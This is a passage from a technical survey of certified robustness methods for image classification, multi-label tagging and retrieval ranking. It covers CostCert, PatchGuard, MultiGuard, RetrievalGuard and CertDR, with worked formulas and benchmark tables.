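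PatchGuard also removes suspicious evidence before adding up the scores. For each label, it discards the window of w neighbouring features that most favours that label. Suppose "dog" has an evidence total of t outside the patch and the attacker adds e inside it. The discarded window has the most evidence for "dog", so it contains at least e, whether or not it covers the patch. At most t therefore remains, however much evidence the attacker adds.

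The patch and PatchGuard's mask both remove evidence for the correct label. PatchGuard certifies a top-1 prediction if, for every possible patch position, the correct label's remaining evidence exceeds every other label's evidence outside the patch. The mask also removes evidence from unaltered images, which lowers accuracy on them.

CBN (Clipped BagNet), an earlier defence, also uses small regions but limits the size of their scores instead of masking them. For lists, both methods consider each patch position and compare the smallest total the correct label could have with the largest total each other label could have. If, at every position, fewer than k other labels could reach the correct label's smallest total, the correct label is certain to stay in the top k.

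The test is valid but stricter than necessary. Each comparison assumes that the attacker gives every available vote to that competitor, so the test counts the same votes again for each competitor. With 999 wrong labels and 50 strips under the attacker's control, the comparisons together allow for 49,950 extra votes, although the attacker has only 50.

### CostCert and the price of leaving the list

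CostCert, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, counts each vote once. They illustrate it with 17 strips, where nine vote for the correct label, "panda", four for "dog" and four for "cat". A patch can touch three strips, and its worst position is on three that voted for "panda".

| | Panda | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on the original image | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Votes outside the patch | 6 | 4 | 4 |
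| Largest totals that comparison in pairs allows | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| One result of an actual attack | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Comparing labels in pairs shows that "dog" and "cat" might each overtake "panda", so this method certifies only that "panda" stays in the top three, which guarantees nothing when there are only three labels. To push "panda" out of the top two, though, an attacker would have to raise both "dog" and "cat" to six votes, which takes two extra votes each, or four in total. The attacker has only three, so CostCert certifies that "panda" stays in the top two. It can't certify the top one, because raising "dog" alone takes only two votes.

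For one patch position, let a be the number of votes for the correct label outside the patch, and c_1, c_2 and so on the competitors' votes there, from highest to lowest. The fewest votes that would push the correct label out of the top k is

cost = Σ from i = 1 to k of max(0, a − c_i)

CostCert assigns zero cost to a competitor that is already level with or ahead of the correct label, because it assumes that the correct label loses every tie. The label is certified when the cost at every patch position exceeds b, the largest number of strips a patch can touch. The program sorts the votes once per position instead of trying the huge number of ways an attacker could distribute them. After the network had produced the votes, the analysis of all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 1,048 seconds.

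For k = 1, CostCert gives the same result as pairwise comparison without a mask, because an attacker needs to raise only one competitor above the true label. For longer lists, it certifies every image that unmasked pairwise comparison certifies, and some that it doesn't.

The formula also implies that, with 224 strips, a label is guaranteed a place in the top k if it has more than 224/(k + 1) votes from strips outside the patch. That means 113 votes are enough for first place, 57 for the top three and 38 for the top five. These thresholds are the same for every patch size, but a larger patch leaves fewer votes outside it.

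Comparing labels in pairs is the right method for certifying that a harmful label stays off the list, a case the paper does not consider. The attacker needs to promote only that label and can give it every vote the patch affects. The harmful label stays out of the top k if, at every patch position, at least k other labels each have more votes outside the patch than the harmful label's votes outside the patch plus b. For example, suppose b is 50 and, with a 32-pixel patch in one position, ginseng has 100 votes outside the patch, codonopsis 60 and pokeweed 2. Pokeweed can then reach at most 52 votes, so it cannot enter a list of two with the patch in that position.

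### Results on ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues used a vision transformer with 86.6 million parameters as the base model. They wrote their own version of PatchGuard's top-k test, since the original code was not public, and ran every method on the same network. With a patch covering 2% of the image (32 pixels square), they measured:

| k | CostCert, no attack | CostCert, certified | PatchGuard, no attack | PatchGuard, certified | Pairs without a mask, certified |
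|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 41.0% | 68.9% | 43.5% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 52.8% | 78.4% | 52.5% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 59.4% | 82.0% | 57.1% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 87.7% | 66.4% | 85.1% | 62.2% | 52.1% |

The last column and CostCert's certified accuracy come from the same votes, so the 14.3-point difference at k = 5 comes entirely from the proof. PatchGuard's mask recovers part of that difference and gives PatchGuard the higher certified accuracy at k = 1, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.4 points. An operator who uses only the first answer might prefer PatchGuard, but for longer lists CostCert is more accurate both with and without an attack. Combining PatchGuard's mask with CostCert's count might certify still more images, but Zhou and colleagues left that for later work.

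The choice of network matters at least as much as the proof. When Xiang and colleagues ran PatchGuard on strips with a ResNet-50 in 2020, it certified 15.7% of ImageNet images for k = 1 with a 2% patch. The 2025 version with a vision transformer certified 43.5%. CBN's published top-5 figure of 10.0% also comes from an older network, so comparing it with CostCert's 66.4% exaggerates the effect of the better proof.

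On the other two datasets, CIFAR-100 and a set of German traffic signs, the largest patch in the main comparison covered 2.4% of the image. With a patch of that size, CostCert's certified top-5 accuracy was 68.4% on CIFAR-100 and 66.8% on the traffic signs, compared with 63.9% and 58.4% for PatchGuard.

### What happens at 96 pixels

A patch 96 pixels wide covers 18% of the image and touches 114 of the 224 strips, so only 110 votes are safe even when every strip votes for the correct label. When labels are compared in pairs, each of the other 999 could receive the other 114 votes and overtake the correct one. The method can therefore certify only the top 1,000, which is the entire vocabulary. In the experiments, the certified top-5 and top-10 accuracy of both PatchGuard and the version without a mask fell to zero at this patch size.

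An attacker who controls 114 votes can raise one wrong label to 110 votes, but would need 220 to raise two. CostCert therefore certified that the correct label would stay in the top two for all 2,365 ImageNet images on which every strip had voted correctly. It certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images across the three datasets for lists of five and ten labels.

No voting method with these strips can certify a top-1 label against a patch wider than 93 pixels, because the attacker would control at least half the votes. By the cost formula, a top-2 certificate is possible up to 131 pixels and a top-5 certificate up to 168, but only for images whose strips agree almost perfectly.

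For a photograph of a marmot with a 16-pixel patch, all three methods certify the correct label in first place. At 48 pixels, CostCert certifies it within the top 4, PatchGuard within the top 7, and comparison without a mask only within the top 1,000. At 80 pixels, CostCert certifies it within the top 11, and the other two only within the top 1,000. A list of eleven may still be useful for a second model to re-rank, but few shoppers would read all of it.

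### One patch of a known size

All these figures assume a single patch no larger than a stated size. That size is measured in pixels of the photograph, so a sticker may be within the limit when photographed from a distance but exceed it in a close-up. Shopping apps encourage users to fill the frame with the product, which also enlarges any sticker on it.

Overestimating the patch size is safe but lowers certified accuracy. When the patch size increases from 1% to 3%, CostCert's certified accuracy falls from 46.1% to 37.0% for k = 1 and from 69.6% to 64.0% for k = 5. The operator can calculate these figures from the same votes because the strips do not depend on the patch size. PatchGuard needs a new mask for each size, and a larger mask discards more genuine evidence.

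Two 32-pixel patches side by side can affect more votes than one patch. If they are far enough apart, they can touch 100 strips, leaving 124 safe votes. A label would need nearly all of those votes to be certain of first place, but only 38 to be certain of a place in the top five. Xiang and colleagues discuss extending PatchGuard to several patches, but Zhou and colleagues tested CostCert only with one square patch and did not run real attacks against it.

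### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

Nobody appears to have published a top-k certificate for patches since CostCert. The same research group has continued with methods that slide masks over the image. These usually recognise objects better than strip-based methods do, because each masked copy shows most of the picture. But their proofs require all the masked copies to agree on one label, so they can certify only the first answer.

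*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that guarantees a warning when a patch has changed the answer, including for some images whose masked copies get different answers, but the warning doesn't recover the original answer.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses images that may already carry a patch. Earlier masking methods cannot certify an image after a successful attack, because one of the masks covers the patch and restores the original label, which disagrees with the false label on the unmasked image. MRCert applies up to four masks at once and uses the pattern of disagreement to decide whether the image has no harmful patch, one, or more. With 16-pixel patches on ImageNet, it achieved an adversarial certified accuracy of 35.1%, compared with 0% for PatchCURE, the best earlier masking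 method.

CostCert's published figures are based on unaltered test images with known labels. An operator could use set stability to certify a list for an image that may already carry a patch, because restoring the original pixels is a change within one patch. With strips, every label on the list must lead every label off it by more than b votes, counting only strips outside the patch, for every possible patch position. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many images would pass that test.

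## How can several correct labels be certified together?

One way to certify several correct labels is to compute a certified radius for each label separately and count the labels whose radius is at least the size of the attack. This count is a valid lower bound on the number of correct labels the system still returns under attack, but it is often too low.

### Why separate certificates count too few labels

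Certifying labels separately can undercount how many correct labels will remain on the list, because removing either of two labels is easier than removing both. For example, in a photograph of a cat on a table, one permitted perturbation might push "cat" off the list and another might push off "table", while none pushes off both. Neither label has a certificate, so the separate count is zero, although every attacked list still contains at least one of the two.

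Correct labels also compete with each other for places in the list. A single-label certificate for "cat" treats "table" as one more competitor, even when both are correct. If the list has one place and the two labels are equally probable, either can displace the other, so neither has a certificate, although the list would be right with either label.

MultiGuard (Jia et al., NeurIPS 2022) certifies the correct labels as a group. It adds Gaussian noise, as the single-label l2 certificate does. For a perturbation limit R, it computes the certified intersection size e, which means that at least e of the image's d correct labels are among the k returned labels for every perturbation with l2 norm at most R.

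### Several labels per noisy copy

The base model predicts k′ labels for each noisy copy, where k′ can differ from k, the length of the final list. The label probability p_i is the chance that label i is among these k′ labels, so the probabilities of all labels add up to k′ instead of 1. The smoothed classifier returns the k most probable labels.

For one label, the earlier bounds still apply, because a copy either names the label or doesn't. Call them L(p) and U(p):

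L(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

U(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ)

For a group of labels with total probability P, a name picked at random from the k′ names on a copy has probability P/k′ of belonging to the group. This value lies between 0 and 1, so the same formulas apply. Multiplying by k′ turns the result back into a total, so the group keeps at least k′L(P/k′) and reaches at most k′U(P/k′). Jia and colleagues prove this with a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma that handles several labels at once.

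### What a successful attack would require

The proof is by contraposition. If an attack leaves fewer than e correct labels on the list, at least d − e + 1 correct labels are missing and at least k − e + 1 wrong labels are present. Every label on the list is at least as probable as any label off it, so the most probable missing correct label is no more probable than the least probable of those wrong labels. If the bounds rule this out, no permitted attack can leave fewer than e correct labels on the list.

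The attacker does best by removing the d − e + 1 least probable correct labels and promoting the s = k − e + 1 most probable wrong ones. Let p_e be the e-th highest probability among the correct labels and q_s the s-th highest among the wrong ones. As in the single-label proof, the least probable promoted label is at most as probable as the average of any group of promoted labels. Here the removed labels also give a bound, because the most probable of them is at least as probable as the average of any group of them.

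Let A_u be the sum of the u highest probabilities among the labels the attacker removes, and B_v the sum of the v lowest among those the attacker promotes. At least e correct labels remain if

max{ L(p_e), max over u of (k′/u) L(A_u/k′) } > min{ U(q_s), min over v of (k′/v) U(B_v/k′) }

where u runs from 1 to d − e + 1 and v from 1 to s. The program finds the largest e that passes by binary search, which works because the condition never gets easier as e grows. If no value passes, the certified intersection size is zero.

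With one correct label and k′ = 1, the left side is L(p_l) and the right side is the minimum from the single-label equation, so the condition reduces to the single-label certificate.

### Two correct labels against two wrong ones

Suppose σ = 0.5, k′ = 1 and k = 2, and the model predicts "cat" and "table" on 30% of the copies each, and the wrong labels "dog" and "sofa" on 20% each.

To remove both correct labels, the attacker has to raise both wrong ones above them. The correct labels together have 60% and the wrong ones 40%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.60) = 0.2533 and Φ⁻¹(0.40) = −0.2533, the condition for e = 1 is

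Φ(0.2533 − R/σ)/2 > Φ(−0.2533 + R/σ)/2

It holds until R/σ reaches 0.2533, so the radius is 0.5 × 0.2533 = 0.127. At that distance, each of the four labels could have a probability of 25%.

To remove only one correct label, the attacker has to raise one wrong label above it. The radius for keeping both correct labels is therefore 0.25 × (−0.5244 + 0.8416) = 0.079, the same as the radius of each label's separate certificate. At a limit of 0.1, the number of correct labels certified to survive is zero with separate certification and one with joint certification.

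Both groupings contribute to the larger radius. For e = 1, the inequality gives:

| | Wrong labels taken singly | Wrong labels taken as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels taken singly | 0.079 | 0.095 |
| Correct labels taken as a pair | 0.100 | 0.127 |

The advantage over separate certificates also depends on the length of the list:

| List length | Each label, separately | At least one, jointly | Both, jointly |
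|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.100 | impossible |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.095 | any radius | 0.095 |

When the list has one place, neither "cat" nor "table" can be certified separately because they tie, but the list is certain to contain one of them up to a radius of 0.100. When it has three places, two wrong labels cannot fill it. Joint certification does not help here if the operator needs both labels.

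Grouping is less useful when the model outputs more labels per copy (a larger k′). For two correct labels at 30% each and R/σ = 0.5, the single-label bound guarantees each label 15.3%. The group bound guarantees the stronger label 20.1% if k′ = 1, but only 13.5% if k′ = 3. The inequality therefore uses the better of the two bounds on each side.

### The cost of estimating the probabilities

Jia and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the probability of every correct label and an upper bound on that of every wrong one, using the same Clopper-Pearson method and Bonferroni correction as in the single-label case. They also cap the wrong labels' total probability at k′ minus the sum of the correct labels' lower bounds, since all the probabilities add up to k′.

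Jia and colleagues use 1,000 noisy copies per image by default, far fewer than the 100,000 used for the single-label results. In the cat example, with a vocabulary of 20 labels and an allowed error of 0.1%, 100,000 copies would reduce the two radii from 0.127 and 0.079 to 0.113 and 0.071. With 1,000 copies, a correct label's lower bound is 24.5% and a wrong label's upper bound is 25.3%, so the procedure certifies nothing. Close cases like this one need more copies. On real images, they found that certified accuracy rose with the number of copies and then levelled off.

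A shortcut that the paper does not use would rescue the example. If k′ = 1, the operator can count the copies that name any correct label and compute a single lower bound P on that share. Even if the wrong labels hold all the rest, at least one correct label stays on the list up to

R = σ [Φ⁻¹(P) + Φ⁻¹(k/(k + d))]

With 600 such copies out of 1,000, P is 55.1% and the radius is 0.064. For d = 1 this is the BinoCP formula.

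### Certified precision, recall and F1

For one image, Jia and colleagues turn the certified intersection size into three scores:

| Score | Formula | Two correct labels, k = 3, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified top-k precision | e/k | 1/3 |
| Certified top-k recall | e/d | 1/2 |
| Certified top-k F1 | 2e/(d + k) | 2/5 |

Precision is the share of the list that is certain to be correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that is certain to be on the list. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The score for a dataset is the average over its images.

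The main test used 500 images from VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 20 labels. The team trained the base model on noisy images, with k′ = 1, k = 3 and σ = 0.5. At an l2 limit of 0.5, the scores were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct label separately | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |
| MultiGuard without the group bounds | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |

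MultiGuard guarantees an average of 0.94 correct labels per list of three, compared with 0.73 for separate certificates. Without its group bounds, MultiGuard does slightly worse than separate certification, probably because the separate certificates still average over groups of competitors. The two methods are equivalent at k′ = 1 when an image has one correct label, so the gain should come entirely from images with at least two correct labels.

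The precision figure is probably low partly because the images have few distinct labels. Jia and colleagues give an average of 2.5 objects per image, but their scores fit an average of about 1.4 distinct labels (0.94 divided by 66.4%), so the 2.5 probably counts repeated objects, such as two dogs. If so, even a perfect list of three labels would have a precision of only about 47%.

They report no error bars because the results have formal guarantees. But the guarantees cover only the bound for each image, not how well the 500 images represent the rest. With that sample size, the standard error of each recall figure is at most about two percentage points, much less than the difference of 14.8 points.

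The team also tested 500 images each from MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE, a collection of Flickr photographs with 81 labels, using k′ = 3 and k = 10. MultiGuard again scored higher than separate certification on all three measures, though the paper gives these results only as curves. MS-COCO images contain 2.9 objects on average, so the precision of a ten-label list can't average above 29%, even without an attack, and recall is more informative for lists that long.

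### Choosing k and k′

Raising k improves recall at every perturbation size, because a longer list has room for more correct labels. It reduces precision when there is no attack, since most of the added labels are wrong, but precision then falls more slowly as the perturbation grows.

Raising k′ has the opposite effect on robustness. All three scores start higher without an attack but fall faster as the perturbation grows. The benefit is clearest in a photograph with one dominant object. If the model may name only one label per copy and names "person" on 90% of them, all other labels share the remaining 10%, and chance errors may push a boat in the background out of the returned set. With two names per copy, the model can name the boat as well. But the attacker can then change two names on every copy, which weakens the group bounds. An operator who expects only small perturbations might therefore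 prefer a larger k′.

### Several labels and one patch

There is still little certified work on multi-label images. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) cites MultiGuard as the existing certified defence for multi-label classifiers and extends certification to adversarial patches. Nobody appears to have improved on MultiGuard's l2 certificate or combined it with the diffusion denoisers that raised single-label results, although its theorem allows any base model.

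PatchDEMUX treats each label as a yes-or-no question and returns every label with a positive answer, so the number of labels varies. To certify each answer, it uses PatchCleanser, a single-label masking method in which at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it lies. If the model's answer for a label is correct under every pair of masks, no permitted patch can change that answer.

Certifying each label separately again underestimates what survives, because a single patch can be in only one place. Jacob and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a dog, a bicycle and people. In a simplified version, the image has two vulnerable positions:

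| Patch position | Dog | Bicycle | People | Labels at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | At risk | At risk | Safe | 2 |
| Near the top | Safe | Safe | At risk | 1 |

Every label is at risk from a patch at some position, so certifying each label separately guarantees none of them. But a patch at any one position can put at most two of the three labels at risk, so at least one always remains and certified recall is 1/3. The improved method counts the labels at risk at each position and uses the highest count as the worst case. It applies the same reasoning to wrong labels that a patch might add.

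Precision means something slightly different here. The list can grow under attack, so certified precision is the number of correct labels certain to remain, divided by that number plus all the wrong labels that a patch might add. By changing the threshold for a positive answer, the operator can trade precision for recall. On about 41,000 MS-COCO images, with a vision transformer and a patch covering 2% of the image, certified precision was:

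| Method | At 25% certified recall | At 50% | At 75% | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each label separately | 95.4% | 51.0% | 22.7% | 41.8% |
| Accounting for patch position | 95.7% | 56.0% | 26.4% | 44.9% |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. On images that were not attacked, it was 91.1% without the defence and 85.3% with it, a modest drop. Certified average precision was much lower, which Jacob and colleagues attribute partly to small objects, since a mask can hide them completely. It was higher on VOC 2007, at 56.0%.

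Larger patches require larger masks, and certified average precision on MS-COCO fell almost to zero when the patch covered 32% of the image. The refinement for patch position also assumes a single patch, but the separate certificates extend to several patches if the underlying single-label method does.

### The certificate gives a number, not names

Suppose a photograph has the correct tags "person", "car" and "gun", and MultiGuard certifies that at least two stay on the list. Certified recall would be 67%, but the guarantee would still hold if an attacker removed "gun" every time, so it would not protect a filter that looks for weapons. If one tag matters most, the operator should certify it separately with the single-label method.

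MultiGuard's theorem works for any chosen set of labels, including one that leaves out some of the correct ones. If "gun", "rifle" and "pistol" all trigger the filter, the operator can certify that at least one of the three stays on the list. "Person" and "car" then count as competitors, even though they are correct.

Some uses only require a guarantee of how many labels are correct, not which ones. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) applies MultiGuard's guarantee, under the name "multi-label smoothing", to watermarks hidden in images, because a detector can check a watermark by counting how many of its bits match.

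Counting jointly also hides differences between labels. Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2024) list this as a weakness of their position-based method in *WIP*, a workshop paper on the forerunner of PatchDEMUX. It could be important because, under their separate certificates, labels that appear less often had less protection on average. Average certified recall on MS-COCO was 33.7% with every label weighted equally and 38.6% with every occurrence of a label weighted equally. Some of this difference is present without an attack, when the two figures were 58.0% and 61.8%.

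*Robustness Verification of Multi-label Neural Network Classifiers* (Mour and Drachsler-Cohen, 2024) presents MuLLoC, a verifier that determines for every label whether any permitted change could add it to the list or remove it. MuLLoC first tries quick tests, which settled 96.84% of the labels, and solves an exact optimisation problem for the rest. Its answers have no failure probability, but classifying all the labels took 23 minutes on average on convolutional networks. MuLLoC checks each label separately, so its answers don't replace a joint certificate. In the photograph of the cat on the table, it would report that an attacker can remove "cat" and can remove "table", but not whether the attacker can remove both at once.

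## What can be certified about retrieval and the order of results?

Unlike a classifier, an image search engine doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels. It turns the query image and every item's picture into embeddings and ranks the items by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Merchants add and remove items every day, so the possible answers change even when the network does not. An attacker also has more options than against a classifier, because altering either the query or an item's picture changes the distance between their embeddings.

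The guarantee an operator needs depends on which picture the attacker can alter. Someone who wants to hide a copied photograph alters the query so that the search misses the original, a risk that *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) raises for systems that trace where images come from. The operator then needs a guarantee that the results include the original. A merchant may instead retouch one product's picture so that it appears in searches where it doesn't belong, in which case the operator needs a guarantee that the results exclude that product. A seller with hundreds of listings can alter many pictures at once, so the operator needs a guarantee that the results exclude each of those listings and include the legitimate products that they could together push out.

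### From movement to rank

Suppose that a search ranks items by distance and that an attack can move an embedding by at most m. Moving the query's embedding changes every distance by at most m. One item may move m closer while another moves m farther away, so two items cannot swap places if their distances differ by more than 2m. If the attacker alters only one item's picture, only that item's distance changes, so a gap larger than m is enough to preserve its order relative to the other items.

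For example, a shopper photographs a lamp. The right lamp is at distance 0.40 from the query, lamps B, C and D are at 0.50, 0.70 and 0.85, and a counterfeit is at 1.10. To push the right lamp out of the top two, an attacker has to bring both B and C closer to the query than the right lamp, so the relevant gap is the 0.30 between the right lamp and C. To enter the top three, the counterfeit has to be closer to the query than C, and the gap between them is 0.40.

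| What the attacker alters | Right lamp stays in the top two for m below | Counterfeit stays out of the top three for m below |
|---|---|---|
| The query | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| The counterfeit's picture | no limit | 0.40 |
| Every picture except the right lamp's | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Every item's picture | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| The query and every item's picture | 0.075 | 0.10 |

The second row has no limit because one listing cannot fill two places. More generally, an attacker who controls n listings can lower an honest seller's item by at most n places, however much the pictures change. If a search shows at most one result per seller, even a seller with hundreds of listings can therefore lower the item by only one place. This guarantee requires no proof about the network.

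The operator must recheck inclusion certificates after adding items to the catalogue and exclusion certificates after removing items. A new item can invalidate an inclusion certificate, but under a query attack it can do so only if it is closer to the query than the right lamp or at most 2m farther away. Removing an item cannot push the right lamp off the list, but it can move the counterfeit up.

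The 2m rule is exact only when the two items lie on opposite sides of the query. An operator who knows the embeddings can calculate how far the query must move before item i overtakes item j:

(D_i² − D_j²) / (2‖v_i − v_j‖)

where D is an item's distance from the query and v its embedding. For lamp C and the right lamp this gives 0.15 if they lie in opposite directions from the query and 0.20 if they lie at right angles. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) treats a closely related problem, the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier which compares each input with stored examples.

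### RetrievalGuard

None of this helps without a limit on m, and ordinary networks have no useful one. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, obtained one by averaging the embeddings of many noisy copies of an image, and presented the result as the first provably robust method for image retrieval. If no embedding is longer than F, a perturbation of length r moves the average by at most

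m = 2F [2Φ(r/2σ) − 1]

Let d be the distance to the nearest wrong item minus the distance to the nearest right one. The top result stays right as long as m is below d/2, which gives a certified radius of

R = 2σ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + d/(8F))

"Right" here means that the item belongs to the same class as the query, so the attacker may still change which item of that class comes first.

The same argument covers longer lists, which the team left to future work. A list of k items contains a right one unless k wrong items are closer than the nearest right item, so d becomes the distance to the k-th nearest wrong item minus the distance to the nearest right one. In the lamp example, with F = 1 and σ = 1, the radius is 0.06 for the top result, 0.19 for the top two and 0.28 for the top three.

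These radii are small given how heavy the noise is. Since d cannot exceed 2F, no image can have a radius above 1.35σ. A radius of 0.5 requires a gap of 0.79 at σ = 1 and 1.53 at σ = 0.5. Gaps this large are hard to achieve in a catalogue full of similar lamps.

Yihan Wu and colleagues tested the method on Online Products, a collection of 120,053 product photographs. They trained a ResNet-50 on 11,318 classes and tested it on 1,000 others, so the search had to work for products the network had never seen. They report certified recall only as curves. With more noise, they could certify larger radii, but recall at small radii fell. Networks trained on noisy images did better in every setting.

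The experiments used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took about three minutes on one graphics card. With that many copies, the method's formula subtracts 0.068 from every measured gap to account for sampling error, and the method rejected about 4% of the queries it had answered correctly. With 10,000 copies, it subtracts 0.215 and rejected 14% of such queries.

The procedure also smooths the catalogue, which at three minutes per picture would take 50,000 hours for a million items. Smoothing the catalogue is unnecessary if the attacker can alter only the query, because the proof works for any fixed item vectors. The operator could store one ordinary embedding per item and smooth only the query, which would also roughly halve the deduction for sampling error. Smoothed queries might match ordinary item embeddings less well, but the experiments did not test this.

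### Image retrieval since 2022

Later work has mostly certified tasks close to retrieval, rather than a ranked list of pictures. *LipSim* (2023) builds a similarity measure on a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so an attack cannot move the embedding further than it moves the image. Its certified results are for deciding which of two pictures is more like a third. Its retrieval test gave no certificate, but measured how well the results for attacked queries matched in meaning.

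*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* repeated such a test with a stronger attack. It searched 15,000 MS-COCO photographs and let the attacker change every pixel value of the query by up to 4 steps out of 255. In the examples shown, LipSim did not return suitable pictures under attack, and only an adversarially trained version of CLIP, which has no certificate, still did. This does not contradict LipSim's proof, because on an image 224 pixels square such an attack can have an l2 length of about 6, twelve times the usual limit of 0.5.

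Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, bound the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the attacked image. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If S is the average of (1 + cosine)/2 between noisy copies and the original, then

cosine after attack ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1

One method puts a denoiser before an existing encoder and a small correcting network after it, so the encoder needs no retraining. It also provides certificates for classification and for the top result when an image is matched against fixed texts.

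The bound is coarse for long catalogues. With S = 0.95 and r equal to half of σ, the cosine is at least 0.75, so the embedding may have turned by up to 42 degrees. The bound then rules out a swap between two items only if their angles from the query differ by more than 83 degrees. Even at r = 0, the angles must differ by more than 52 degrees, because the bound compares a smoothed embedding with an ordinary one.

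Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, define a robustness radius for the whole list as the size of the largest perturbation that leaves the set of k neighbours unchanged. For each query, their method retrains the network slightly so that a special patch sends the query to an invented class. It then ranks other pictures by how readily the same patch sends them to that class. They argue that the set stays the same under perturbations up to γ/2L, where γ is the query's lead in the invented class and L is the Lipschitz constant.

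That argument does not certify the list. A large lead shows that the query stays in the invented class, but the list can still change if the k-th and (k + 1)-th pictures are nearly tied. Ghosh and colleagues also assume a value for L instead of computing one. They are right to criticize ordinary embeddings, however, because without an explicit gap at the end of the list, nothing guarantees that its members stay the same.

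With a fixed threshold, items do not compete for a place in the results. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) certifies perceptual hashes, short codes that systems use to recognise copies of known images. The smoothed system answers "match" or "no match" for each pair of pictures. If a share p of the noisy copies of the query give the same answer, that answer holds for changes of size up to σΦ⁻¹(p), or 0.64 for p = 0.90 and σ = 0.5, but only for changes to the query. Adding other pictures to the database cannot invalidate the certificate, since each pair has its own answer, but the number of matches can grow without limit.

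### Certified ranking of words

The most developed certificates for ranked lists are for text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, consider an author who replaces words in a web page with synonyms to move it up the results. They call a ranking certified top-K robust if every document below position K is guaranteed to stay excluded from the top K.

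Their method, CertDR, scores many copies of each document with random synonyms and averages the scores, which lie between 0 and 1. An attack can raise the average by at most o, which depends on how much the synonym lists of the original and substituted words overlap. The list is certified if

s_K − s_(K+1) > o

where o is the largest value for any lower document. This limit grows quickly with length. If each of the 58 words in an average passage had an overlap of 99%, o would already be 0.44.

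Chen Wu and colleagues tested 200 queries from each of two web search collections. The table gives the share of queries whose lists CertDR certified, with the language model BERT as the ranker:

| K | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 3.0% |

Longer lists generally reduce the certified share because scores near the cutoff tend to be closer together, which also makes set stability harder to certify. The smoothing also made the search worse. A standard score for how high the first relevant document appears fell from 0.44 to 0.36.

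The definition assumes that nobody alters the documents already in the top K, so a top-ten certificate doesn't cover an important attacker, the seller in eighth place who wants to be first. On certified lists, 40% of the attacked documents below tenth place still rose, which the guarantee allows as long as they stay out of the top ten.

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not require knowing the attacker's synonyms. It hides a random share of the words in each copy, much as randomized ablation hides pixels, and its guarantee covers an attacker who replaces a limited number of words with any others. The paper reports certifying 58% of queries at K = 10, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. It also reports certifying more than 20% of top-ten candidates with up to 30% of the content changed.

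The certified figures depend on a bound that appears to be wrong. As printed, it multiplies the share of copies that contain a changed word by the probability of choosing one particular copy, although the share already accounts for that probability. For example, if each copy keeps two words of a four-word text, there are six possible copies, and three of them contain any given word. If the attacker changes one word and the ranker scores a copy 1 when it contains the new word and 0 otherwise, the average score rises from 0 to 1/2, but the printed bound allows a rise of at most 1/12.

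For a passage of 58 words with 17 hidden, the extra factor is smaller than one in a hundred trillion, so almost any gap passes the test. Without this factor, a single changed word could affect 71% of the copies. The bound also includes the ranker's average score for the attacked text, which Jiawei Liu and colleagues estimate from random samples instead of taking the worst case. The 58% is therefore not a reliable certified share. Tests with actual attacks do not depend on this bound, and they suggest that hiding words helps. With 60% of the words hidden, the success rate of keyword stuffing against BERT fell from 92.9% to 33.3% for the top ten.

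None of these text results applies to pixels. A limit on changed words says nothing about an altered photograph, and a shop that certifies its product descriptions has no protection for its product pictures. The comparison at the cutoff does carry over, though. Suppose that a search averages a similarity score between 0 and 1 over noisy copies of an item's picture. If the attacker alters only that picture, the item stays out of the top k up to

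σ [Φ⁻¹(s_k) − Φ⁻¹(s_h)]

where s_k is the k-th highest score among the other items and s_h the altered item's score. With scores of 0.60 and 0.45 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.19. The operator would have to compute this separately for every query, whereas a limit on embedding movement for one picture serves all queries.

### Why order is harder than membership

In 2020, Jia and colleagues listed certified ranking as future work, since their theorem covers only inclusion in the top k. In 2022, Chen Wu and colleagues listed certifying a fixed order as future work for text. Nobody appears to have published a certificate for the complete order of an image list since then, although one can be derived from the existing bounds.

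Membership depends on the gap at the end of the list, but order depends on every gap down to that point. Take the ginseng photograph from the l2 example, with codonopsis at 45%, ginseng at 40%, balloon flower at 10% and pokeweed at 5%. For each pair of neighbours, the top-1 form of the radius equation gives the distance within which they cannot swap. At σ = 0.5:

| Neighbours | Cannot swap up to |
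|---|---|
| Codonopsis and ginseng | 0.032 |
| Ginseng and balloon flower | 0.257 |
| Balloon flower and pokeweed | 0.091 |

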